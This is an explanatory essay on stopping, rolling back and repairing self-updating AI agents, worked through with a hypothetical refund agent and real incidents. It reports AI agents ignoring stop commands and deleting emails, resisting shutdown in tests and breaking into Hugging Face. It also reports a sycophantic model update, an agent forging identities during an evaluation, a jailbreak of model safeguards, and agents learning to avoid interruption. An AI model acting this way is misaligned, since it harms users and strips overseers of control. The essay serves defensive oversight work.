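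Since only part of the database had changed, good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. The errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after staff stopped the automatic updates and then restored an earlier file. Anyone rolling back a self-updating agent should also stop its updates before restoring an earlier version, or the next update may overwrite the repair.

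Cloudflare already released code in stages and could roll it back automatically, but changes to its configuration, meaning the settings and data that code reads, could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. After a second outage with a similar cause, on December 5, Cloudflare prioritized closing this gap. Its plan, "Fail Small", requires each team to define in advance how a configuration change will spread, which measures show that it has failed, and what happens if it does.

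Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that the work was complete. Its new system, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, and reverses it if the network's health declines. Software that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare expects a repeat of November's fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic. That seems plausible, although only a real fault would confirm it.

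An agent's memory can also bypass a staged release. A team may test a new model for weeks and release it to 1% of users, while a one-sentence note saved overnight reaches every customer by morning. The agent follows that note much as a computer follows code. Other files around a model can have similarly wide effects. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter shared by all Gemini models caused errors for almost two hours before Google restored the old settings. The staged release should therefore cover everything that can change the agent's behaviour, including any file that the agent writes for itself.

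There are two reasonable objections. One is that some updates are urgent. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out security data quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. The shop may also need to act fast if a fraud ring finds a weakness on a Friday night. It could allow a faster route for updates that only make the agent more cautious, such as one that sends all water damage claims to a clerk. Even these updates need a brief canary, since CrowdStrike's faulty file was also a protective measure.

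Gergely raises the other objection in *The Pulse*, arguing that staged configuration makes little sense for smaller companies because it takes a lot of work to build and then slows down every release. This is fair for a company that would have to rebuild a global network and has little to lose from an outage. It is less persuasive for an agent that pays out money, especially since a harness that already handles every request can send 5% of them to another version with a fairly simple rule.

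### Harms that users like

A canary also depends on measuring the right thing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

The update had been through most of the stages that an operator would want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the results of tests on stored prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the experts had no test results to support their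 impression. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but had a bad effect together. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. A larger or longer A/B test with the same measures would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. The refund agent has this problem too, because customers who receive refunds they don't deserve rarely complain. Its canary needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on whether the customer is pleased, such as a clerk's judgment of whether each payment was right.

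OpenAI took the weekend to recognise the problem, even though the update was in full use. Late on Sunday it made a quick change to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users therefore had the faulty version for roughly three days after full release before the rollback started.

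OpenAI then changed its release process so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's opinion or an imperfect measure. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to expert testers, committed to announcing even subtle updates, and considered letting volunteers try some models before the general release. The power to block a release is the most useful of these changes for a self-updating agent. A clerk who finds the candidate's decisions odd should be able to hold the candidate back for a day while someone reads more cases, without first having to prove that something is wrong.

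### Restoring an earlier version

Rolling back an agent takes several steps, and their order matters. The shop first takes the faulty version out of service, sends its unfinished claims to clerks, and switches off the nightly rewriting. It then copies the faulty version and its records to a place where nothing can run them. Deleting them too soon would destroy the evidence staff need to find out what went wrong.

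Next, the harness restores the weights, prompt, memory, tools and workflow together, from one saved version. Restoring them separately can create a combination that nobody has tested. Suppose the agent saved a note saying that water damage claims need no photo, and the next night removed the photo step from its claims skill. If the shop restores the old memory but keeps the new skill, the note is gone but the agent still won't ask for photos. If an outside company supplies the model, the shop also has to check that the old model version is still available.

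Restoring the old memory also throws away useful changes made since then, such as preferred languages that 200 customers have recorded. The shop can easily keep those entries if it stores them separately from the agent's own rules. Cloudflare lacked such a separation in February 2026, when a faulty cleanup program began deleting customers' network addresses. Engineers couldn't simply return the network to an earlier state because customers' settings shared a database with the instructions that ran the live network (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

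The shop should practise the whole procedure on a copy and time it. If a rollback takes a day, the refund agent can make up to 2,000 more decisions before it finishes, unless the shop can send claims to clerks in the meantime.

### Memories derived from a bad one

If the shop discovers a bad note several nights after the agent wrote it, the agent may have built other things on it.

| Night | What the agent saves | What it draws on |
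|---|---|---|
| Monday | A note that water damage claims need no photo | Twelve honest claims |
| Tuesday | A skill for settling damage claims in one reply | Monday's note and that day's quick refunds |
| Wednesday | A summary stating that customers value refunds without questions | Ratings from customers the skill served |

Deleting Monday's note would leave Tuesday's skill in place, and a search for "water" or "photo" might not find the skill. Chen and colleagues call such derived items descendants and cite an experiment, SkillJack, in which attackers planted harmful records and the agent derived a skill from them. After the original records were deleted, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through skills still succeeded. SkillJack involved a deliberate attack, so the figure may not apply to honest mistakes, but the refund agent's skill would also survive the deletion of its source.

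The harness has to record which notes, cases and skills the agent used each time it saved something new, so that staff can start from the bad note and follow the links forward to its descendants. Some links will still be missing. Wednesday's summary came from customer ratings that contain no reference to Monday's note, even though the note caused the refunds that led to those ratings. The harness therefore also has to record which notes the agent loaded when it decided each case.

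The safest alternative is to restore Sunday's memory and discard everything the agent has written since, apart from simple entries such as language preferences. If the agent makes thirty changes a night and staff discover the note after ten nights, this discards up to 300 changes. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 15 hours. Most shops would lose little by discarding ten nights of notes, particularly as the agent can learn the useful ones again.

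The restored agent can also learn the bad lesson again, because the twelve honest claims are still in the shop's files and another nightly review could draw the same conclusion from them. Before switching updates back on, the shop should run the review on a copy of the restored agent and check what it writes. The shop could also add a reminder, which the agent can't edit, that photos are required because some claims are false.

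Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has already derived from a bad memory or skill. Most of the defences they reviewed screen new memories, restrict their use or block a harmful action, and they note that blocking one action leaves its cause in place. SafeEvolve, one of the closer attempts at repair, retires skills that accumulate too much risk. Agents never loaded a retired skill again in its tests, but the tests didn't establish whether those skills had already influenced other parts of the agent. An operator therefore can't assume that retiring a bad skill removes everything derived from it.

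A period without incidents after the repair is also weak evidence that it worked, because an unsafe skill may have no effect until a particular request triggers it. In the study that tested SafeEvolve, Chen and colleagues report that all 21 agent setups wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. The shop should therefore test the restored agent with claims designed to trigger the old rule, and record which memory stores it checked and which it couldn't inspect.

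### Repairing what happened outside

If the photo rule attracted 100 false claims a day for four days, the shop would have lost $16,000, and restoring Sunday's memory would recover none of it. The shop would have to take compensating actions, such as reclaiming wrong payments, paying customers the agent wrongly refused, and correcting emails that promised something untrue. Some effects can't be remedied, such as a customer's bank details being sent to a stranger, so limits on tools matter more than the ability to roll back.

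Stopping the harm is often much quicker than repairing it. Cloudflare's cleanup program was supposed to remove only the addresses that customers had asked to drop, but a bug made it select the rest as well. It removed them gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks. The repair took more than four additional hours. Staff restored about 800 blocks fairly quickly, but another 300 had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and staff had to send those settings back to every machine on the network. Tuber and Trumic report that Cloudflare plans to add an automatic stop for changes that happen too quickly or too widely.

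For the refund agent, staff would first list every case in which the faulty version loaded the bad note or a note derived from it, then decide what each customer is owed. A clerk or a tested program should make the corrections, under the same payment limits as the agent, because a mistaken correction can do further harm. The shop may decide to leave some wrong refunds alone, since demanding $40 back from an honest customer who was never asked for a photo could lose more goodwill than the money is worth.

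Corrections can overload a system that has just recovered. When Google's checking software restarted in June 2025, so many copies tried to read the same database at once that Google's largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. If the shop reopened 400 claims in one morning, its clerks would have 20 hours of work at three minutes a claim, on top of the day's new requests. The shop would do better to reopen the claims in batches, starting with customers who are still waiting for money.

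## Building a stop that works

A rollback starts with taking the faulty agent out of service, which can be difficult. In 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found an email agent deleting her messages. She typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", naming the open-source program that ran the agent, but neither message stopped it. According to a short account in the Open Legal Blog Archive, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process by hand. It had also ignored a step that required her confirmation.

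A typed message to stop reaches the model as more text to process alongside its task, and the model may ignore it. A kill switch has to work whatever the model does, so it acts on the harness, like the separate supervisor program in Ouroboros. In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep the switch out of the agent's reach.

### What a stop has to reach

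On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents after several incidents in which agents took unsanctioned actions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its advice that operators should always be able to "pull the plug". Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC also wants operators to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. The agency is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

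For the refund agent, a full stop would cover seven things:

| What to stop | How the shop does it | What happens if the stop misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Block the connection to the model | The agent keeps planning new actions |
| Running processes | End the agent's programs from an account it can't use | A script it started keeps paying a list of refunds |
| Credentials | Cancel its passwords, access keys and open sessions | Any surviving program can still log in |
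| Network | Block its connections to other systems | It can still send emails or data |
| Queued work | Hold payments and emails that are waiting to go out | Refunds go out an hour later |
| Sub-agents | Stop every agent that it has started | A helper finishes the job |
| The update loop | Switch off the nightly rewriting and hold any candidate | A new version starts work in the morning |

Several of these overlap, which is useful because any one of them may fail. Many servers automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, so a process that staff kill may be running again a few seconds later. The restarted process will do little harm if it can no longer log in or reach the payment system. The shop should block payments first, since that is where it loses money, and then work through the rest.

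Canceling an agent's credentials may also not take effect immediately. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warns about systems that check an agent's permission once and then rely on the stored answer. If the shop's payment system did this, it might keep accepting refunds from an agent whose access had ended, so it should check permission for every payment. The NCSC recommends credentials that expire quickly, which would also end the agent's access if nobody managed to cancel it.

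Sub-agents are harder to find. The same joint guidance notes that agents may start other agents, or pass tasks on, in ways the operator can't always see. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical operator who suspends an agent that redirects military shipments. The screen confirms the suspension, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The shop can reduce this risk by making the harness the only way to start a sub-agent and giving each sub-agent a credential that stops working when its parent's does.

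Queued work can continue after every part of the agent has stopped. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. Staff have to check whether each payment is pending or complete, and whether they can still stop it.

### Pausing actions and pausing learning

A self-updating agent needs one switch to stop its actions and another to stop its learning, because it can keep learning after it stops acting. Suppose the shop blocks the refund agent's payments at 3 p.m. but leaves the nightly review running. The review covers that day's cases, including the faulty ones and those that failed because payments were blocked. The agent might save a note that the payment system is unreliable and that it should try each refund several times. The agent that staff switch back on the next day would then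 be worse than the one they switched off, and different from the version they had investigated.

The shop can also pause only the learning, so that a frozen version keeps handling claims. This makes sense when the current version is performing acceptably but staff are worried about how further updates might change it, or when they need a few days to work out which note caused a small fault. It causes little disruption, since customers still get their refunds. If the current version is already paying people wrongly, the shop has to pause claims handling as well as learning.

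For an agent that updates its weights, such as Cursor's Composer, pausing learning means stopping training and the release of new checkpoints. The operator also has to set aside the data gathered during the fault. Otherwise the model could learn from that data in the next training run, after everyone thinks the problem is over.

### Stopping at once or under control

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 can be safer for a machine with a heavy saw blade, which may coast for longer without power than it would if the motor braked it.

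An agent can have the same problem. When the refund agent approves a claim, it pays the customer, marks the order as refunded and sends an email. If the stop comes just after the payment, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded. A clerk who takes over the claim may then refund the same $40 again. A controlled stop would refuse new claims, give the agent 30 seconds to finish the current one, and then cancel its access.

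Those 30 seconds are harmless if the agent is just slow or confused, but an agent stuck in a loop that pays 60 refunds a minute could pay another 30, worth $1,200. The shop should stop the agent immediately if it is sending money or personal data to the wrong place, and use a controlled stop for most other faults. The shop can make an immediate stop less damaging by having the harness record each refund before sending it and the payment system refuse a second payment for the same claim. A clerk can then see what happened and can't easily pay twice.

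The operator also has to choose a safe state for the system to be in after a stop. For the refund agent, this means that claims wait in a queue for clerks and no payments go out. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends settings that make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and designs that keep some functions working when others fail. For example, the shop could leave order lookup on so that customers can still track their parcels.

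The right safe state depends on what causes harm. Cloudflare is changing its software so that it can let web traffic through without checking it for bots if it receives a corrupt settings file. Blocking the traffic would take customers' websites down immediately, while a few extra bots do less damage. By contrast, a refund agent that passed claims without checking them would give money away. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping at once could split customer records between the old and new locations, so its safe state may be the end of the last completed batch.

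### How much harm happens before the stop

A simple formula gives the harm an agent can do before a stop takes effect:

harm = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect) × cost per action

Suppose the refund agent gets stuck in a loop and pays 60 refunds a minute, averaging $40 each. Staff take ten minutes to notice and five to decide what to do, and the stop takes another minute to take effect. The shop loses 60 × 16 × $40, or $38,400.

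| Arrangement | Refunds a minute | Minutes until the stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice and stop the agent | 60 | 16 | $38,400 |
| The same, with a cap of 10 refunds a minute | 10 | 16 | $6,400 |
| An automatic trigger | 60 | 2 | $4,800 |
| The cap and the trigger together | 10 | 2 | $800 |

The cap is the more dependable of the two because it works even if no person or software detects the fault. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day, fewer than 1.5 a minute on average, so a cap of ten would rarely delay an honest customer. A daily limit alone would protect the shop less. If the limit were $80,000, enough to grant every request on an ordinary day, the shop could lose the full $38,400 to the loop without reaching it.

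The formula should use long delays rather than typical ones. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* warns that an average response time can hide the occasional long delay that matters most. If the loop starts at night and nobody notices for six hours, the shop loses about $878,000 without a cap and $146,000 with one. The article also counts the time it takes to confirm that the stop worked, because the agent may still be running while everyone assumes it has stopped.

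An incident in July 2026 shows how quickly a prepared team can respond. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber evaluation when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. AISI reports that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, declared an incident and stopped all related evaluations. According to Eurasia Review, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the discovery.

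By then, an agent had already submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to get it approved, though a human maintainer refused it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the researchers found 19 actions involving real people or organisations across ten runs, and no evidence of real-world harm. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the models' usual cyber filters were off, so this was a harsher test than most operators would run. But even a one-hour response was too late to prevent the submission, so operators have to block in advance any single action that can do serious damage.

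### Automatic triggers and false alarms

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. An automatic trigger avoids most of the delay of waiting for a person, but it will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly.

The frequency of false alarms depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the refund agent pays an average of five refunds a minute in its busiest hour, and claims arrive independently. If the trigger goes off at more than ten refunds in one minute, the chance of at least one false alarm in that hour is 56%. Raising the threshold to 20 would make a false alarm unlikely even over a whole year of busy hours. It would hardly delay detection of the loop, which reaches 20 refunds in 20 seconds.

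The trigger must count the refunds the agent attempts, including those the cap blocks. If it counted only completed refunds, a cap of ten a minute would keep the total below 20, and the trigger would never fire.

False alarms are worth tolerating when they are cheap. In the example above, the trigger saves the shop $33,600 each time the agent gets stuck in a loop. If a false alarm costs $200 in delayed claims and staff time, the trigger breaks even at 168 false alarms for every real loop. The shop should aim for far fewer, because a clerk who has seen fifty false alarms may switch the agent back on without checking.

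The response can also depend on how strong the warning is. After a mild surge in refunds, the system could send claims over $20 to a clerk, while a payment to the wrong account would stop everything. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes gateways that monitor for spikes in an agent's calls or unusually large data requests.

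In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond what their operators allowed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies call for shutdown policies that also cover monitor outages and tampering. An agent should not keep full autonomy when nobody can see what it is doing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also advise automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Pausing similar agents makes sense when a self-updating agent runs as several copies, because copies that share a memory also share any bad notes in it.

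A rate trigger catches loops but misses slow faults. The note that water damage claims need no photo might produce 100 false claims a day, or one every 14 minutes, which would look like ordinary business. If the shop took ten days to find the fault, it would lose $40,000, slightly more than the loop cost it in 16 minutes. Only clerks who check whether refunds were justified are likely to catch this kind of fault.

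### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known example of a missing stop comes from share trading. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

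Knight was updating its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. It installed the new code in stages starting July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. When orders carrying the flag arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

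Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the old code, so Power Peg kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. At an average loss of $115 a trade, each minute of delay cost Knight about $10 million.

Knight could have detected the fault before it lost anything. Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

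Once trading began, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If they had built up at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen relied on people to notice problems, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

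Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. Its technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Because they rolled back the code before stopping the router, those seven servers started running Power Peg too, which raised the number of faulty servers from one to eight.

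The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year. Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that it complied, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

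RTS 6, the EU's standards for automated trading, is more explicit about stopping. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses, and it must be able to tell which algorithm sent each order. It must also limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

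That last rule would suit the refund agent. The shop could have the harness stop the agent after 200 refunds until a clerk had checked a sample, which would limit the loop to $8,000 in refunds even if every other alarm failed. The kill function has the same weakness as any other stop. It cancels waiting orders but leaves completed trades in place.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

Knight had no way to halt its router, but an untested switch can also cause a failure. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare was changing its network to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch meant for misbehaving rules. They followed the standard procedure, which had worked in earlier incidents.

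The tool worked through a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on a rule of that type (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later piece of code still tried to read the rule's results. Because there were none, the code failed, and so did the requests it was handling. The bug had been there for years. The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

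The refund agent's harness could easily have a similar bug. Suppose staff switch off a faulty fraud-checking tool, and the payment code treats the missing answer as a clean result. The stop would then remove the check and let the payments continue.

The switch also took effect across the whole network within seconds. That speed is necessary in an emergency, but turning off an unneeded testing tool was routine, and Cloudflare could have done it gradually. The shop should have both a fast and a gradual option, and use the fast one only when waiting would do more harm.

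Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post on software reliability, strongly supports kill switches but points out that every safety feature adds complexity and therefore new ways to fail. An operator without a kill switch would be in Knight's position, but the added complexity is a reason to keep the switch simple and test it often.

### The stand-down drill

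The obvious way to find such faults is to stop the agent on purpose. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill and argues that agents should have no access to an organization's systems until they pass one. It adds that agents that work together need to be tested together, citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

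In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a practical way to test a stop command. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued message and a queued account update, then withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. A green light on the dashboard doesn't count as evidence, so someone independently checks whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, whether the credentials no longer work, and whether the logs recorded what happened.

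For the shop, the test agent could be a copy of the refund agent with pretend money, 20 claims in progress and at least one sub-agent at work. The pass criteria might be:

| Check | The agent passes if |
|---|---|
| Payments | The payment system accepts no refund more than one minute after the order to stop |
| Queued work | The waiting email and account update never go out |
| Credentials | Every password, key and open session fails when staff try it |
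| Sub-agents | All of them have stopped, and none has started another |
| Updates | No new note or skill takes effect that night |
| Unfinished claims | Staff can find all 20 and see which ones the agent has paid |
| Restart | The agent stays off until a named person switches it on |

Staff should take the answers from the payment system, the mail server and the login records, because the agent's own report could be wrong. If there is a single failure, the whole drill fails. The shop should also record how long the slowest stop took, since the harm formula uses that figure.

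One successful drill is weak evidence. By the rule of three, even 20 drills without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 15%. Software could stop the copy 300 times over a weekend, at a different moment each time, which would lower that bound to about 1% if every stop worked. The copy may differ from the live system, though, so the shop should also stop the real agent now and then, on a quiet weekday when clerks can take over. The NCSC similarly suggests running early experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

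The shop doesn't have to repeat the drill for every nightly note, because the switch sits in the harness, where the notes can't alter it. But it should do so whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or permission, or a new way to delegate work. For example, a skill that schedules refunds for later would create a queue that earlier drills didn't cover. The October 2026 practices also advise confirming that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident.

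### When an agent learns from being stopped

Stops can affect what an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent that receives no further reward after a stop may learn to prevent stops, or to seek them out when continuing would bring negative reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for such problems, includes one in which the agent can disable its off-switch by pressing a button, which a safe agent does not press.

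Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward without any further interruptions. Such an agent therefore has no learned reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends partly on how it learns. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the targets are

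Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + the largest Q(s′, b) over all possible actions b

Here *r* is the reward just received and s′ is the new situation. Sarsa uses a′, the action that came next, even if staff forced it. Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the agent took it.

Suppose the refund agent can handle a claim through the payment page, which earns 10 points, or through a bulk tool that makes more mistakes and earns 8. Staff stop half the claims on the payment page for spot checks, and a stopped claim earns nothing. They never stop the bulk tool.

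| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the payment page | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 |
| Estimate for the bulk tool | 8 | 8 |
| What the agent learns to prefer | The bulk tool | The payment page |

The Sarsa agent has learned to use the worse tool because staff don't interrupt it there. Nobody rewarded it for avoiding checks, and it doesn't need a concept of a check to learn this. A Q-learning agent leaves the forced stops out when it estimates the value of the payment page, so it still rates the better tool higher.

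Q-learning has this advantage only if the agent still explores enough to learn, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. If staff stopped every claim on the payment page, the agent would never discover that finishing one earns 10 points. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the chance that an interruption takes effect therefore starts below 1 and rises towards 1. This may be acceptable in training, but no operator could accept an emergency stop that sometimes does nothing.

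The harness also has to record that staff stopped the task. If it logged a stopped claim as a payment attempt that earned zero, Q-learning would average the tens and zeros as Sarsa does, and would also come to prefer the bulk tool.

Staff should score what the refund agent did before a stop, so that a wrong payment still counts against it. Discarding every stopped case could backfire, as it did with Composer's invalid tool calls, because the agent could learn to provoke a stop whenever a claim was going badly.

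These results come from simple learning methods and apply only loosely to language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups policy gradient methods, the kind most often used in reinforcement learning for language models, with Sarsa. A simple modification can sometimes make such methods safely interruptible. Live training like Cursor's could therefore be vulnerable if users or staff often interrupt the agent.

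An agent that learns by writing notes has no Q values, but its notes could lead to the same result. After a week of spot checks, the refund agent might save a note that claims go through faster with the bulk tool. The note would be true, and a clerk who didn't know about the spot checks might approve it. The October 2026 practices recommend recovery procedures that don't reinforce the behaviour behind an incident or make later incidents harder to detect. For the shop, this means keeping records of stops out of the material used in the nightly review, and checking for several nights after a stop whether the agent has started sending its work where staff can't interrupt it.

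## Who may order a stop, and what a stop costs

A kill switch needs someone who is both allowed and willing to use it. On February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but none did, and he died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses this case to argue that a stop depends on more than a working button. It also depends on who has the authority to order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose judgment of that evidence counts. Testing the button in a drill doesn't answer these questions.

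### Choosing who may stop the agent

Several parties could stop the refund agent, and they differ in what they know and what they can reach.

| Who | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer on call | The whole agent, within minutes | May hesitate for fear of blame |
| The shop's management | The agent, and any plan to keep using it | Hard to reach at night |
| The model's developer | The model, for one customer or for all of them | Can't tell whether a refund was justified |
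| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it order | Often hears of a fault late, and relies on the company to act |
| An automatic rule | Whatever the harness controls, within seconds | Misses faults that nobody defined in advance |

The engineer on call should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, because an unnecessary stop costs the shop so little. Let *p* be the chance that something is really wrong, H the harm if the agent keeps running, and C the cost of stopping it. Stopping is worthwhile when

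p × H > C, or p > C/H

If a false alarm costs $200 and an hour of the payment loop costs $24,000 (ten refunds a minute at $40 each), the engineer should stop the agent whenever the chance of a real loop is above 0.8%. A vague suspicion is usually enough to pass such a low threshold, though nobody can estimate a probability that precisely at three in the morning. Management should put this rule in writing beforehand and never punish a false alarm. Otherwise the engineer has good reason to wait, because they would be blamed for a $200 mistake while the shop would get the benefit of avoiding a $24,000 loss.

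The same calculation comes out differently for the model's developer. If 10,000 businesses use the model and each would lose $200 an hour without it, withdrawing it costs $2 million an hour. One shop's runaway agent doesn't justify that, although the developer could reasonably suspend that shop's account. A stop with wider effects should require more evidence and a more senior person to order it.

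Restarting the agent requires more caution than stopping it. The engineer who stopped it overnight may not know what caused the fault, so the person named to restart it should first see evidence of the repair.

Sometimes someone outside the company acts first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Until then, Hugging Face could only defend its own systems, because OpenAI had authority over the agents and didn't know what they had done. The refund agent's victims might also notice a fault before the shop does, so the shop should give its bank and payment company a phone number that reaches the engineer on call.

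### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already in use. Both were versions of its most capable model, released on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking and some other dangerous subjects. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks.

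The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it was a private letter from the Commerce Department under export-control rules. Anthropic needed US permission before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world.

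CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A developer that can't tell which users an order covers has to cut off every user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, says that companies now need to consider whether to have controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks would make the next stop more precise but would require companies to collect sensitive information about every user.

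The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models and reported that all of them, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

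Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and it had given Moussouris the report. But the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders have had little to check the company's account against. The order may have been an overreaction, or officials may have known something they didn't disclose.

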